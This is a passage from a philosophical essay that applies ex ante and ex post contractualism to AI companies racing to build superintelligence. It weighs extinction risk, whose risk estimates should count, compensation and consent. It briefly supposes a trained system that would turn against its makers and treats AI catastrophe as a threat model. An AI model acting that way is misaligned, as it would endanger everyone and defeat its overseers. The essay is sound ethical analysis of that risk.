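A better reply adapts an argument from Steuwer. He holds that people who would not be allowed to save themselves at another person's expense cannot complain when a third party, with no reason to favor them, also declines to save them that way. The dying patient would not be allowed to impose an 8 percent risk of death on even one unwilling stranger to be cured, so the patient cannot complain when a company refuses to impose that risk on everyone. This reply depends on the idea that exposing people to a risk of death needs more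 justification than failing to save them. The same idea counts against Bostrom's comparison with surgery, since a surgeon endangers only the person who might benefit and who can refuse.

### Do future people have complaints?

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people care about other things besides how long they live. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to respond with disbelief rather than accept even a 1 percent chance. He offers no survey, and people might refuse partly because they doubt they would live to 1,000. But his guess is plausible, and if he is right, life expectancy is a poor measure of what people have reason to want.

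Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake and a young person an earlier one for a grandparent's, and he thinks these roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive now, and that he himself also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves to a later paper. (He also complains that Bostrom ignores consent.)

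Ex ante contractualists may have to leave out future people too. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, kill or hurt existing people, and cause them psychological harm. She argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the harms to existing people. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so we would have nobody to justify their absence to.

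Comparing two launches shows a drawback of this view. One has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill one person in five, at random. Each living person has the same prospects under both, and Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. But only the first launch could end humanity. If only living people's prospects count, an ex ante contractualist has no reason here to prefer one launch to the other.

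A contractualist can reply that living people lose something else when humanity ends. Parents, scientists and people who plant trees do things whose point depends on somebody coming afterwards, so they have their own reasons to want humanity to continue. This is a good reply to Bostrom because it lowers the risk that people would accept for a longer life. But it makes the importance of extinction depend on how much the living happen to care about the future. Someone who rejects this explanation can still accept Scanlon's theory, which covers only what we owe to each other and leaves room for other values.

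Future people can complain, at least if AI leaves them powerless or under a permanent dictatorship. They can do so even if they would never have existed had the company acted differently, which is possible because any choice made now affects who meets whom and which children are born. Scanlon's generic reasons depend on a person's position rather than their identity, and anyone living under the dictatorship would have reason to reject a principle that permitted it. A company that lowers the risk of extinction by helping one government dominate the rest may therefore improve the prospects of everyone alive while wronging people born later.

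Some philosophers doubt that these complaints are strong on the ex ante view. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Emma Curran argues that people in the distant future usually have only very weak claims on us to reduce catastrophic risks, because any one project is very unlikely to make a difference to any one of them. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), Bob Fischer similarly argues that if contractualists judge by prospects, they should favour reliable work, such as the Against Malaria Foundation's distribution of bed nets, over efforts to prevent extinction.

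Suppose a donation could either cut the risk of extinction by one in a million or cut a few hundred children's risk of dying from malaria by one in 500 each. With eight billion people alive, the first option saves 8,000 lives on average, and the second saves about one. But each child has 2,000 times as much at stake as anyone who benefits from the cut in extinction risk, so an ex ante contractualist who does not add up different people's claims would protect the children.

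The same reasoning does not help an AI developer. A donor barely changes any one person's risk of dying in an extinction, but the companies in the examples raise or lower that risk by whole percentage points. Each living person therefore has a serious complaint against a company that raises it, even if the interests of future people are not counted.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

We have no trials of superintelligence like those officials can consult when choosing a vaccine, so whether a company improves people's prospects depends on whose estimates we use. The estimates of the four quantities in the preemptive argument currently come from the company that wants to build superintelligence.

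Developers do know things that outsiders don't. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Häggström quotes, Amodei says that people who don't build AI systems every day badly misjudge how easily neat theoretical stories about AI turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory work has given Amodei reasons to expect the dire predictions to be wrong in humanity's favour, he owes everyone those reasons. He also suspects that Amodei is highly motivated to press ahead, probably more by glory and ambition than by money, and that this motivation may distort his reasoning.

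The motive doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. But a developer is well placed to estimate only one of the four quantities, the risk from its own system. The other three depend on what rivals will do and how governments will respond, which engineers have no special ability to predict.

Even honest companies will make mistakes, and those that overestimate how much they would reduce risk are the ones that join. Suppose ten companies are each considering a project that would slightly raise everyone's risk, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would lower risk. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 89 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is for each company to give weight to others' decisions to decline the same project.

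Experts also disagree widely about the level of risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on building superintelligence, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds it. Bostrom runs his models with initial risks from 1 to 99 percent. This disagreement matters for his comparison because a 5 percent risk is acceptable under every assumption in the table, while a 99 percent risk is acceptable under almost none.

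Disagreement about the size of the risk matters less for the preemptive argument, which depends on how much lower the risk is with a careful developer than without one. Someone who puts those risks at 2 and 4 percent agrees with someone who puts them at 40 and 80 percent that the careful developer helps. Disagreement about whether care makes any difference matters more. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone no matter who built it, a careful company would barely reduce the risk by building it first, and might do harm by bringing the disaster sooner.

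Small differences in risk are also very hard to measure. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of failing each safety test, and one with a 20 percent risk has a 20 percent chance. He remarks that such tests cannot reliably tell the two apart. If the risk stayed constant, a system would have to pass about twenty tests in a row before the results favoured the lower figure by ten to one. A company that claims to have cut the total risk from 20 percent to 17.2 percent is claiming much more precision than these tests provide.

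The best option is to use the estimate that the available evidence supports, as judged by people with no stake in the answer. Steuwer says that contractualists need a test based on evidence because a test based on how things turn out cannot guide anyone's choices. If each person could use their own estimate, a parent who wrongly believed that a vaccine was poisonous could block it for everybody, so a false belief cannot be enough to make rejection reasonable. Using the company's estimate would make the company the judge in its own case.

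Sometimes the evidence supports only a range of estimates. Consider the developer that has a 40 percent chance of winning and would pose a 10 percent risk if it won, when the risk would be 20 percent if it stayed out. If informed people's estimates of the risk from a rival winning after it joins range from 21 to 30 percent, the total risk is between 16.6 and 22 percent. The midpoint, 19.3 percent, is slightly better than staying out. But informed people at the upper end can say that, on a reasonable reading of the evidence, the developer is making their prospects worse.

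People at the lower end can say the same if the company stays out, so requiring everyone's agreement would settle nothing unless we treat building and staying out differently. There is some reason to do so, since a company that builds and is wrong has helped to kill people, whereas one that stays out and is wrong has failed to protect them from somebody else. If that difference matters, a gain of 0.7 points at the midpoint of a wide range is not enough to justify building.

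### Attitudes to risk

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Scharding (2020) objects that the ex ante approach ignores such disagreement, and that some people could therefore reasonably reject the level of risk it allows.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of such preferences. On the ordinary theory, an 80 percent chance of a benefit is worth 80 percent of the benefit. On Buchak's theory, a cautious person may give the chance of the better outcome less weight. If they square it, for example, an 80 percent chance is worth only 64 percent of the benefit. If the average person squares the chance and superintelligence would add 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33 percent to 18 percent, and for the ten-year-old it falls from 22 percent to 12 percent.

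Attitudes to risk weaken the preemptive argument much less. Suppose a rival will build anyway, so that people face the same good outcome and the same bad one whatever the developer does. Joining the race raises the chance of the good outcome from 80 percent to 82.8. The cautious person, who squares these probabilities, gets 64 and 68.6 percent and so also prefers that the developer join. The same is true of anyone who prefers a higher chance of the good outcome to a lower one. The developer can therefore ignore differences in caution if it is sure the rival will build, but not if it might be starting a race that nobody else would have started.

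Scharding proposes to calculate a population's average risk preference and allow only risk thresholds below it. Companies could then no longer decide how much risk is acceptable by consulting their own staff. But contractualism requires justification to each person, which an average may not provide. If half the population would accept a 10 percent risk for some benefit and the other half only 2 percent, the average is 6 percent, and a limit of 5 percent would expose half the population to more than twice the risk they would accept.

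A contractualist might reply that caution is a taste, like Curious's interest in warning signs, and that Scanlon's theory excludes tastes because it counts only generic reasons. But people in general have good reason to want some control over how much danger they face, so it is hard to dismiss a cautious person's refusal as one might dismiss a dislike of football.

### One person, two descriptions

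Even if everyone agrees on the probabilities and on how to weigh them, there may be no single answer to whether an act improves a person's prospects. In a case that Steuwer adapts from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease X and the other has disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know who has which and has to give both the same treatment.

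Suppose treatment A would restore the patient with disease X to full health, scored at 10, and kill the patient with disease Y, scored at 0. Treatment B would leave both at 4. Deborah and Eric are equally likely to be either patient, so A gives each of them an expected score of 5 and seems better for both than B. But if the doctor thinks of them as the patient with X and the patient with Y, A gives the first 10 instead of 4 and the second 0 instead of 4. Whether A is an ex ante Pareto improvement over B therefore depends on whether the doctor identifies the patients by name or by disease.

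Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, concludes that the idea of a Pareto improvement in prospects is ill defined and gives inconsistent results unless we limit which descriptions of people we may use. She connects the problem to a puzzle raised by the logician Gottlob Frege, in which someone can know that the evening star is bright without knowing that the morning star is, although both are the planet Venus. In *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle*, she argues that almost every policy choice allows many rival ways of describing the same people.

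Ex ante contractualists rely on this idea, so they should be worried. But the problem mostly disappears for human extinction. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, it would kill Deborah, Eric, the patient with X and the patient with Y, and each has the same risk under any description. Because the risk is fully correlated, the preemptive argument avoids a difficulty that arises for vaccines.

The protection does not cover benefits or smaller disasters. An average forty-year-old may expect to live another 40 years, but "the forty-year-old who will die next month" has much more to gain from an immediate launch than "the forty-year-old who will live to ninety-five". A pandemic started with the help of AI might kill only people with a certain gene. A company could then truthfully say that it had lowered the risk for every named person, even though it had raised the risk for everyone who carries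 that gene.

### Chance or ignorance?

Steuwer's distinction between real chance and mere ignorance offers a way to choose between descriptions, by using those that reveal people's objective chances. He illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka.

In both cases, a government has to divert a disaster, either in a way that will certainly cost one man in Florida a leg or in a way that will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In the first case, the Californian who will die is the one with a particular genetic predisposition, though nobody knows who that is. In the second, a truly random roulette wheel will choose the victim. Each named Californian's risk looks the same in both cases, one in forty million, and if that were all that mattered, the government should save the man's leg both times.

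On Steuwer's view, the Californian with the predisposition is already a particular person who is certain to die if the government chooses California, so that person's complaint is not discounted and outweighs the loss of a leg. Before the wheel spins, no particular Californian is certain to die. Each one really does have only a tiny chance of dying, so the government is permitted to choose California.

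A wartime story illustrates the distinction. Steuwer takes it from the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base had only a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Commanders could have raised their odds to one in two by sending half of them with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, but the plan was never adopted. Steuwer varies the case so that nobody knows which planes carry the bombs when the pilots board. Each pilot's estimated risk of death still falls from 75 percent to 50. But half of them are now certain to die, and he thinks the plan is just as objectionable, which would make it a case where lowering everyone's estimated risk does not justify an act.

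Steuwer holds that an outcome can be a matter of real chance even if the laws of physics are not random, as long as the facts at the level of people and their actions don't already settle it. A coin toss meets this standard. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, and the odds are still even as far as anyone knows only because nobody has looked.

He does not discuss AI, so applying his view to it requires inference. How rivals and governments will behave is probably a matter of chance in his sense, since nothing people have yet done settles it. Some of what happens in training may be too. But once a company has trained a system, whether that system would turn against its makers in a given situation may be largely settled, even if nobody can tell. Releasing it would then be like betting everyone's life on a coin that was tossed during training and has already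 landed.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its finished system is deadly, and the danger is entirely of this kind. If it releases the system, the people affected are either all safe or all doomed, so they do not each have a 20 percent objective chance of dying. If they are doomed, the company cannot tell them that they had a good chance and were unlucky. Nor can it rely on the claim that they would have agreed to the gamble. Steuwer gives little weight to agreement that people would withdraw if they knew the facts, and a guardian who knew the system was deadly would refuse on everyone's behalf.

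It doesn't follow that the company must treat the system as if it were certain to kill. In the genetic predisposition case, the government knows that somebody has an undiscounted complaint, but the AI company doesn't know whether anybody does. If it had to give full weight to every complaint that might be valid, it could never release anything. If only the actual facts mattered, the test would depend on something the company couldn't know, and Steuwer wants a test that people can use. The natural solution is for the company to weight everyone's possible complaint by its evidence that the system is deadly, which gives 20 percent again. So for extinction, Steuwer's view and Frick's give the same figure.

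But the comparison with a rival looks different. Suppose the company is certain to get there first if it joins, and its evidence about the two finished systems is as follows:

| The facts | Probability | If the rival's system comes first | If the company's system comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems are safe | 77% | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
| Only the rival's is deadly | 13% | Everyone dies | Everyone lives |
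| Only the company's is deadly | 3% | Everyone lives | Everyone dies |
| Both are deadly | 7% | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |

The company can say that it cuts everyone's risk from 20 percent to 10. But this net reduction doesn't show the 3 percent chance that the company will kill everyone when its rival would have killed nobody. On the company's evidence, it is still more than four times as likely to save everyone from its rival as to kill everyone its rival would have spared, so an ex ante contractualist who allows it to use that evidence can permit it to go ahead.

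Because these facts are already settled, the company could in principle discover them before acting, whereas no amount of study reveals how a fair roulette wheel will land. If the company knew which row was true, it would stay out when only its own system was deadly, and the risk would fall from 10 percent to 7. If it could also convince its rival when both were deadly, the risk could fall to zero. The limits that let Frick's officials skip an expensive test are much weaker when everyone would be a victim, so a company that has not done what it can to learn whether its system is deadly has little justification for treating the danger as a matter of luck.

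## What objections could the people harmed still raise?

Suppose a developer has done what it can to learn whether its system is deadly, and independent experts agree that building it lowers each person's risk. The developer builds the system, which fails and kills people. An ex ante contractualist would tell the victims that, on the evidence, the developer did what was best for each of them. Ex post contractualists think victims can often reject this answer. Their arguments come from cases in which a choice harms some people and spares others, so how well they apply to AI depends on whether a catastrophe would kill some people or everyone.

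### The victim nobody can name

In a case that Suikkanen takes from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a recent war has left one unexploded mine in a field. A hundred labourers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine. A villager could find and remove it with a device only she can use, but she is weak and would catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The explosion would hurt the labourer ten times as much as the pneumonia would hurt the villager.

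An ex ante contractualist has to let her stay in bed, because if pneumonia counts as a burden of 1, each labourer's 1 percent chance of a burden of 10 counts as only 0.1. But she would have to go if she knew that the mine lay in Ann's part of the field, because Ann's complaint would then count as 10. Reibetanz Moreau thinks it is morally irrelevant whether we know Ann's name. On her view, since we know that somebody will be injured, we should count that person's complaint in full even before we find out who it is.

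Michael Otsuka reaches the same conclusion about the Californians and the man in Florida. According to Steuwer, Otsuka would let the man lose his leg even when a random wheel would choose which Californian dies. One might object that Otsuka gets a large complaint only by adding up forty million tiny risks. He answers, as Rüger does about the mine, that one real person will suffer the death those risks add up to.

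An example from the replies to Fischer's argument for bed nets makes the neglect of unnamed victims look worse. One missile will certainly kill some people in Texas, another has a small chance of killing everyone in New York, and the defenders can stop only one. Suppose the first would kill 100 Texans and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight million New Yorkers, which is 800 deaths on average. Each of those Texans has 10,000 times as much at stake as each New Yorker, so an ex ante contractualist who doesn't add up different people's claims would protect the Texans, even if there were only one of them.

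The ex post view does little to strengthen the New Yorkers' complaint either. They will all live or all die, so the chance that at least one of them dies is also 1 in 10,000. If ex post contractualists discount the complaint by that chance, it is no stronger than on the ex ante view.

### Does the ex ante view add people up after all?

Rüger argues that Frick's version of the ex ante view permits the aggregation that contractualists want to avoid. In one example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in a row of glass boxes and forces a bystander to choose where the villain will shoot. If he fires one shot at the last box, its ordinary glass won't stop the bullet. If he fires at the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, and the splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside. If the bystander refuses to choose, the villain will kill all 26.

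On Rüger's scale from 0 to 10, life with the disfigurement scores 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the last box, every contractualist would have the villain fire at the others, because none of them would lose nearly as much as Zeta.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is in which box. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last box. If the villain fires at the 25, each hostage's expected level is 9.52. If he fires at the last box, it is 9.62. An ex ante contractualist who follows Frick must therefore let the villain kill the person in the last box to spare the others a disfigurement. This result depends on how many people are behind heavy glass. With 19, the person in the last box would live, with 20 the options are equal, and with 21 that person would die.

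Rüger thinks the number of hostages should not matter, because adding a hostage doesn't make anyone's disfigurement worse. He cites C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people sitting side by side have equally bad toothaches, nobody suffers twice the pain.

Frick could reply that the number matters only because it changes each hostage's odds, and that every hostage, if asked, would choose the shot at the last box. This reply has force because each hostage would be choosing only for themselves. But it means that a contractualist will protect the person in the last box from dying to spare 25 others a disfigurement only if the glass is clear.

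Steuwer's version of the ex ante view avoids this result. It is already settled who is in the last box, and that person will certainly die if the villain fires at it, so their complaint counts in full. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the level of physics, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them. Steuwer needs them only at the level of people and their actions, but he still has to say when a fact at that level is settled. This is easy in the glass boxes case, but may be much harder for a disaster that depends partly on how people react.

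### Choosing what we would choose if we knew

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against always choosing whatever gives each person the best prospects. They consider choices between an option that gives everyone slightly better prospects and one that gives a much better outcome to whoever ends up worst off. Their real-world example is the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision about whether to recommend mammograms. Screening saves some women's lives but gives many others false alarms and needless treatment, so it could make each woman's prospects slightly worse while greatly helping the few whose cancer it catches in time.

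The advice in their title applies even to someone who will never get the information. The bystander cannot see into the last box, but he knows what a contractualist would do whichever of the 26 hostages he saw there, so he can make that choice now. Frick's vaccine case looks similar. Whatever list of a thousand dying children the officials saw, a contractualist would choose to save those children, even though every child would then need crutches. By this reasoning, the officials should choose the partial vaccine without waiting for the list.

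When there is only one child, the advice doesn't tell officials which vaccine to choose. If they knew that the risky vaccine would work for Ann, they would give it to her, and if they knew it would fail, they would give her the partial one. Since the right choice depends on something they don't know, they have to go by the odds, which favour the risky vaccine.

According to Suikkanen, Frick finds an asymmetry in ex post contractualism odd. If a child named Clara chooses the risky vaccine for herself and dies, she has no complaint. But if a million children receive it, ex post contractualists say the child who dies has a complaint, although her odds were the same as Clara's. Frick thinks it cannot matter to that child that another would have died instead if she had been luckier.

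### For whose sake?

Ex ante contractualists can also ask whom an ex post contractualist is protecting. Steuwer imagines a president explaining the decision to the people it affects. If officials divert the disaster to Florida to save the Californian with a genetic predisposition, they can tell the man who lost his leg that a particular person would otherwise have died. If they divert it to avoid spinning the wheel, no such person exists because the wheel never spins, so nobody will ever be able to tell him for whose sake he lost his leg.

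In another of Steuwer's cases, a pollutant in California's groundwater will make every resident lose a little finger. Officials can neutralise it with a chemical that gives each of forty million people an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. The chance that at least one Californian dies is 63 percent, so if the state government decides, an ex post contractualist may well forbid the chemical. But Santa Barbara County has only about 450,000 residents, and the chance that anyone dies there is slightly over 1 percent. If each small county decided for itself, all of them could release the chemical, and every resident would face the same risk as under the state plan.

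The puzzle about water also applies to AI, because developers often release products in stages. If a system's failures harmed people independently of one another, an ex post contractualist who judged each small country's release separately could allow all of them but forbid releasing the system everywhere at once. To avoid this, ex post contractualists would have to explain why the regulators should consider all the releases together.

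Ex post contractualists also need a rule for disasters that may harm nobody. One option is to discount people's objections for the chance that nobody is harmed. Rüger cites Otsuka, as well as Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), for accounts similar to his own. Ex post contractualists would also like to treat two risks the same if both cause the same number of deaths on average, because dying is just as bad for someone whether or not others die too.

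Steuwer argues that they cannot have both rules. He compares three ways to save the Florida man's leg, each of which gives every Californian a 1 in 40 million chance of dying:

| Threat | What it could do | Chance that anyone dies | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Kills exactly one person at random | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | A separate gun aimed at each person may fire | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | Turns toxic and kills everyone, or harms nobody | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

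If ex post contractualists discount by the chance that anyone dies, the worst-off Californian has a full complaint against the wheel but almost none against the gas. They would then take the man's leg to avoid the wheel but release the gas to save it. To treat the wheel and the gas alike, they would have to add up forty million tiny complaints against the gas, but then they couldn't explain why the football viewers' complaints don't add up to more than Jones's. Steuwer concludes that they should permit the gas. They too would then sometimes neglect statistical victims, which is their usual objection to the ex ante view.

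### Two attempts to save the ex post view

Suikkanen cites Otsuka and Sune Holm, who defend the ex post view in different ways. Holm distinguishes whether a decision is wrong from whether the resulting act is wrong. On this account, giving a vaccine is wrong if it kills someone, and the probability of a death matters only to whether officials should decide to give it. If Clara dies from the risky vaccine, giving it to her was wrong, even though the decision was reasonable. When officials consider vaccinating a million children, they know beforehand that the act will turn out to be wrong, so they should not decide to do it.

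This explains the asymmetry that bothered Frick. It also means that a doctor who did the best thing for a child may have acted wrongly through bad luck alone. James, who denies that chance can make one act more wrong than another, would reject that. Holm claims only that his distinction keeps the ex post view viable.

Suikkanen proposes *risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism*, in which people judge principles by how their lives turned out but may also complain about the risks they had to live with. In an example he borrows from Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put his life in danger. If it does, Smith can complain about both being shot and the risk. Suikkanen lets people add up their own complaints, but not other people's.

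He then argues that his view can favour the risky vaccine. A child who dies from it can complain of death and of having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A child who got the partial vaccine can complain of a paralysed leg and of having lived under a principle that made paralysis certain. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the second child's combined complaint is stronger, and his view permits officials to use the risky vaccine.

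Complaints about risk would have to carry a lot of weight. On Rüger's scale, death is a harm of 10 to a child and the paralysed leg a harm of 2. One natural way to measure a risk is by its expected harm, which is 0.01 for the risky vaccine and 2 for the partial one. The paralysed child's total complaint is larger only if a complaint about risk counts for slightly more than four times the expected harm. But then Smith's complaint about a one in six chance of dying would be about two-thirds as strong as a complaint about death itself, even if the gun never fired. Suikkanen himself allows that the complaint about risk may be much weaker than the one about death.

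He says that some versions of his view will match whatever the right verdicts turn out to be. But a weight chosen to produce the right verdicts cannot explain why they are right. Rüger surveys the ongoing debate in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025).

### When everyone shares the same fate

The risk of extinction has the same structure as Steuwer's gas case, since either everyone dies or no one does. Steuwer doesn't apply the case to AI, so what follows is an inference from it.

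Suppose a developer's system has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. If the developer builds it, it will replace a rival's system that has a 20 percent chance of doing so. The two dangers are independent, so there are four possibilities:

| Which system is deadly | Probability | If the developer stays out | If the developer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |
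| Only the rival's | 17% | Everyone dies | Everyone lives |
| Only the developer's | 12% | Everyone lives | Everyone dies |
| Both | 3% | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |

Building its system lets the developer cut everyone's risk of death from 20 percent to 15. But suppose only the developer's system turns out to be deadly. Everyone about to die could truthfully say that they would have lived if the developer hadn't built it.

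Most of the children who die from the risky vaccine could say something similar about the partial one. They could add that a million children avoided crutches, or had a good chance of avoiding them, because officials chose a vaccine bound to let some children die. Victims of extinction could not add anything like this, because nobody would be left who benefited from their deaths. Had the rival's system been deadly and the company's safe, the company would have saved these same people. It replaced one risk that they would all die with a smaller one.

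The ex post methods therefore give the same answer as the ex ante view. Everyone is equally badly off if the catastrophe happens, so the worst-off person's complaint is 15 percent as strong as a complaint against death if the company builds and 20 percent as strong if it stays out. Each person's risk of death is also 15 percent if the company builds and 20 percent if it doesn't. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's advice doesn't count against building either. With full information, the company would build if only the rival's system were deadly and stay out if only its own were. Neither choice is right in every case, so the company has to decide by the probabilities, as officials do when they vaccinate only Ann.

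Those who die in the 12 percent case have other complaints. One is that the company killed them, whereas if it had stayed out, it would at most have failed to save people from the rival. If a complaint about being killed is one and a half times as strong as a complaint about not being saved, the 12 percent counts as 18 and outweighs the 17 percent in which the company saves everyone. The company may build only if killing counts for less than about 1.4 times as much as failing to save. If it also has to answer for killing people whom the rival would have killed anyway, the limit falls to about 1.13.

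It is less clear that killing should count for more when the same person might be either killed or saved. Suppose that out of every hundred patients, an operation saves 17 who would have died and kills 12 who would have lived. A patient with no better option would want the operation, and would have no reason to want the surgeon to give the 12 deaths extra weight. Unlike AI developers, though, the surgeon can point to the patient's agreement.

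Victims could also complain that the company took a risk it could have avoided. Suppose another month of testing would have cut the company's risk from 15 percent to 12 without changing anything the rival did. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* quotes Yunmeng Cai, who holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. This complaint doesn't depend on ex post reasoning, and the company can't answer it by pointing out that the rival's risk was 20 percent.

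### When some people die and others gain

Many of the disasters that AI could cause would leave most people alive. Suppose a system raises incomes by several thousand dollars a year, but its mistakes in hospitals, power grids and aircraft give each of eight billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If the money is worth the risk to each person, the system improves everyone's prospects, even though about 800,000 people will die.

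The ex post objection applies in full here. Somebody is virtually certain to die, and nobody's extra income matters as much as that person's life. Anyone who saw the list of victims would refuse to let them die to make the rest richer, whoever was on it. An ex ante contractualist can answer that people accept similar risks from cars. But if the extra income went mainly to the company's owners and customers, people like Jeb would have a complaint even before the first accident.

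The preemptive argument also changes if the disaster would kill only some people. Suppose a rival's system would kill a million people at random and the developer's system would kill 800,000, also at random. Building cuts each person's risk from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10,000. Only about 100 of the 800,000 would have died from the rival's system too. The other 799,900 die because the developer built its system, which saves 999,900 different people the rival's system would have killed.

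An ex post contractualist who counts numbers when complaints are equal could still allow this, since everyone involved stands to lose their life. But a victim can now point to other people who lived because the company chose a system that killed them. In the extinction case, each person bore both the chance of being killed and the chance of being saved. Here those chances fall on different people, as they do when a driver refuses to brake for a pedestrian in order to save five patients. People who think killing is worse than failing to save therefore have a much better reason than in the extinction case to count the company's 799,900 victims more heavily. If each victim counts for more than 1.25 times as much as a person saved, the company is not permitted to build the system.

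Ex post contractualists discount a 15 percent chance of extinction to 15 percent of a complaint against death, but they count somebody's complaint in full when 800,000 deaths are nearly certain. This makes the extinction risk easier to justify, even though a 15 percent chance of killing eight billion people causes 1.2 billion deaths on average, 1,500 times as many. They could avoid this result by giving some weight to the number of deaths or to the loss of humanity's future.

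The same system might pose a risk of extinction and also cause smaller accidents. A company that has shown it lowers the risk of extinction has not yet justified those accidents to the people its system injures or kills in the meantime.

### What would the company owe its victims?

Someone who harms others by accident can often compensate them afterwards. Richard Endörfer, in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025), argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why anyone must do so. In his version of Jeb's story, Jeb loses his left arm to aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths and gain nothing from flying, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. Full compensation for the injury would be $500,000.

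Suppose one compensation scheme pays each injured person $500,000, while another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more. Each scheme costs $5 million on average and has an expected value of 50 cents per person. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, people who cared only about expected value would prefer it. An ex ante contractualist would then have to tell Jeb, who has lost his arm, that he has already been compensated with a dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

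One reply is that most people are cautious and would rather have the $500,000 if they are injured. Endörfer accepts that this would rule out the dollar, but he thinks a larger advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would persuade them. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million. He answers that contractualists can't object to the total, only to what each contributor has to pay, and this may be small. Combining the two schemes doesn't help either, because people would give up the later payment for a slightly larger one in advance.

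Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help people in serious trouble when doing so is only a small burden. Endörfer argues that this reply faces a dilemma. If the duty covers only the trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be. If it covers the whole $500,000, the ex post view can permit flying on the same terms, because a fully compensated victim has no weighty complaint left. The ex ante view then loses one of its main attractions, that it forbids less than the ex post view.

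An ex ante contractualist can accept the more generous duty without losing much. After the accident, everyone knows that Jeb is the victim, so his complaint is no longer a matter of chance, and millions of people could each pay a few cents. The ex ante view would still forbid less than the ex post view, because the ex post view seemed too strict in cases where people die, such as the risky vaccine and careful driving, and no payment can make up for death.

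A developer that claims to lower everyone's risk is also offering compensation in advance. Each person's risk falls from 20 percent to 15, and the people whom the system then harms get nothing more. If someone loses an arm or their savings because of the system, the company can compensate them, and it would be callous to reply that their prospects had been good. But compensation doesn't make everything permissible. Endörfer imagines people who may fire a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs as long as they pay for the injury. Both ex ante and ex post contractualists would condemn this, because people have reason to object to the conduct itself.

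Endörfer would forbid a risky practice if somebody is almost certain to die from it and nobody would suffer anything comparable without it. This rules out the system that makes most people richer and kills 800,000. It doesn't automatically rule out a 15 percent risk of extinction. A death is then far from certain, so an ex post contractualist may discount the complaint.

The company could compensate people only in advance, because the catastrophe would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Suppose the rival was only 60 percent likely to build. Everyone would have faced a 12 percent risk if the company had stayed out, and building raises that to 15 percent. If a life were worth $1 million, which is a low figure, the company would owe each person $30,000 for the extra 3 points, or $240 trillion in all, about twice what the world produces in a year. If the rival was more than 75 percent likely to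 build, the company lowered everyone's risk and on the ex ante view would owe nothing. The amount owed therefore depends on a guess about another company's plans.

Rahul Kumar thinks a principle that permits flying must require airlines to take due care and must give anyone they injure a claim to compensation. Endörfer explains that both requirements improve the prospects of people like Jeb, because care makes harm less likely and compensation makes it less severe. Nothing makes extinction less severe for the people it kills, so a developer can reduce their complaint only by making the catastrophe less likely. The developer would have to spend the money that another company might set aside for its victims on safety work before release.

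## Does it matter that nobody was asked?

Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it gives nobody a say in whether to run the risk that remains. Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might put at risk.

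A developer who relies on the preemptive argument would say that this leaves out a second driver, who is about to take the wheel and will certainly jump. The passengers are safer with the first driver, and there might not be time to ask them.

### Consent and justifiability

*Actual consent* is agreement a person really gives, and it can make it permissible to do what would otherwise wrong them. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement a person would have given in an imagined situation, for example if they had been conscious or better informed. Contractualists require only *justifiability to each person*, so a person's actual "yes" or "no" matters only if people have good reason to want principles that make it matter.

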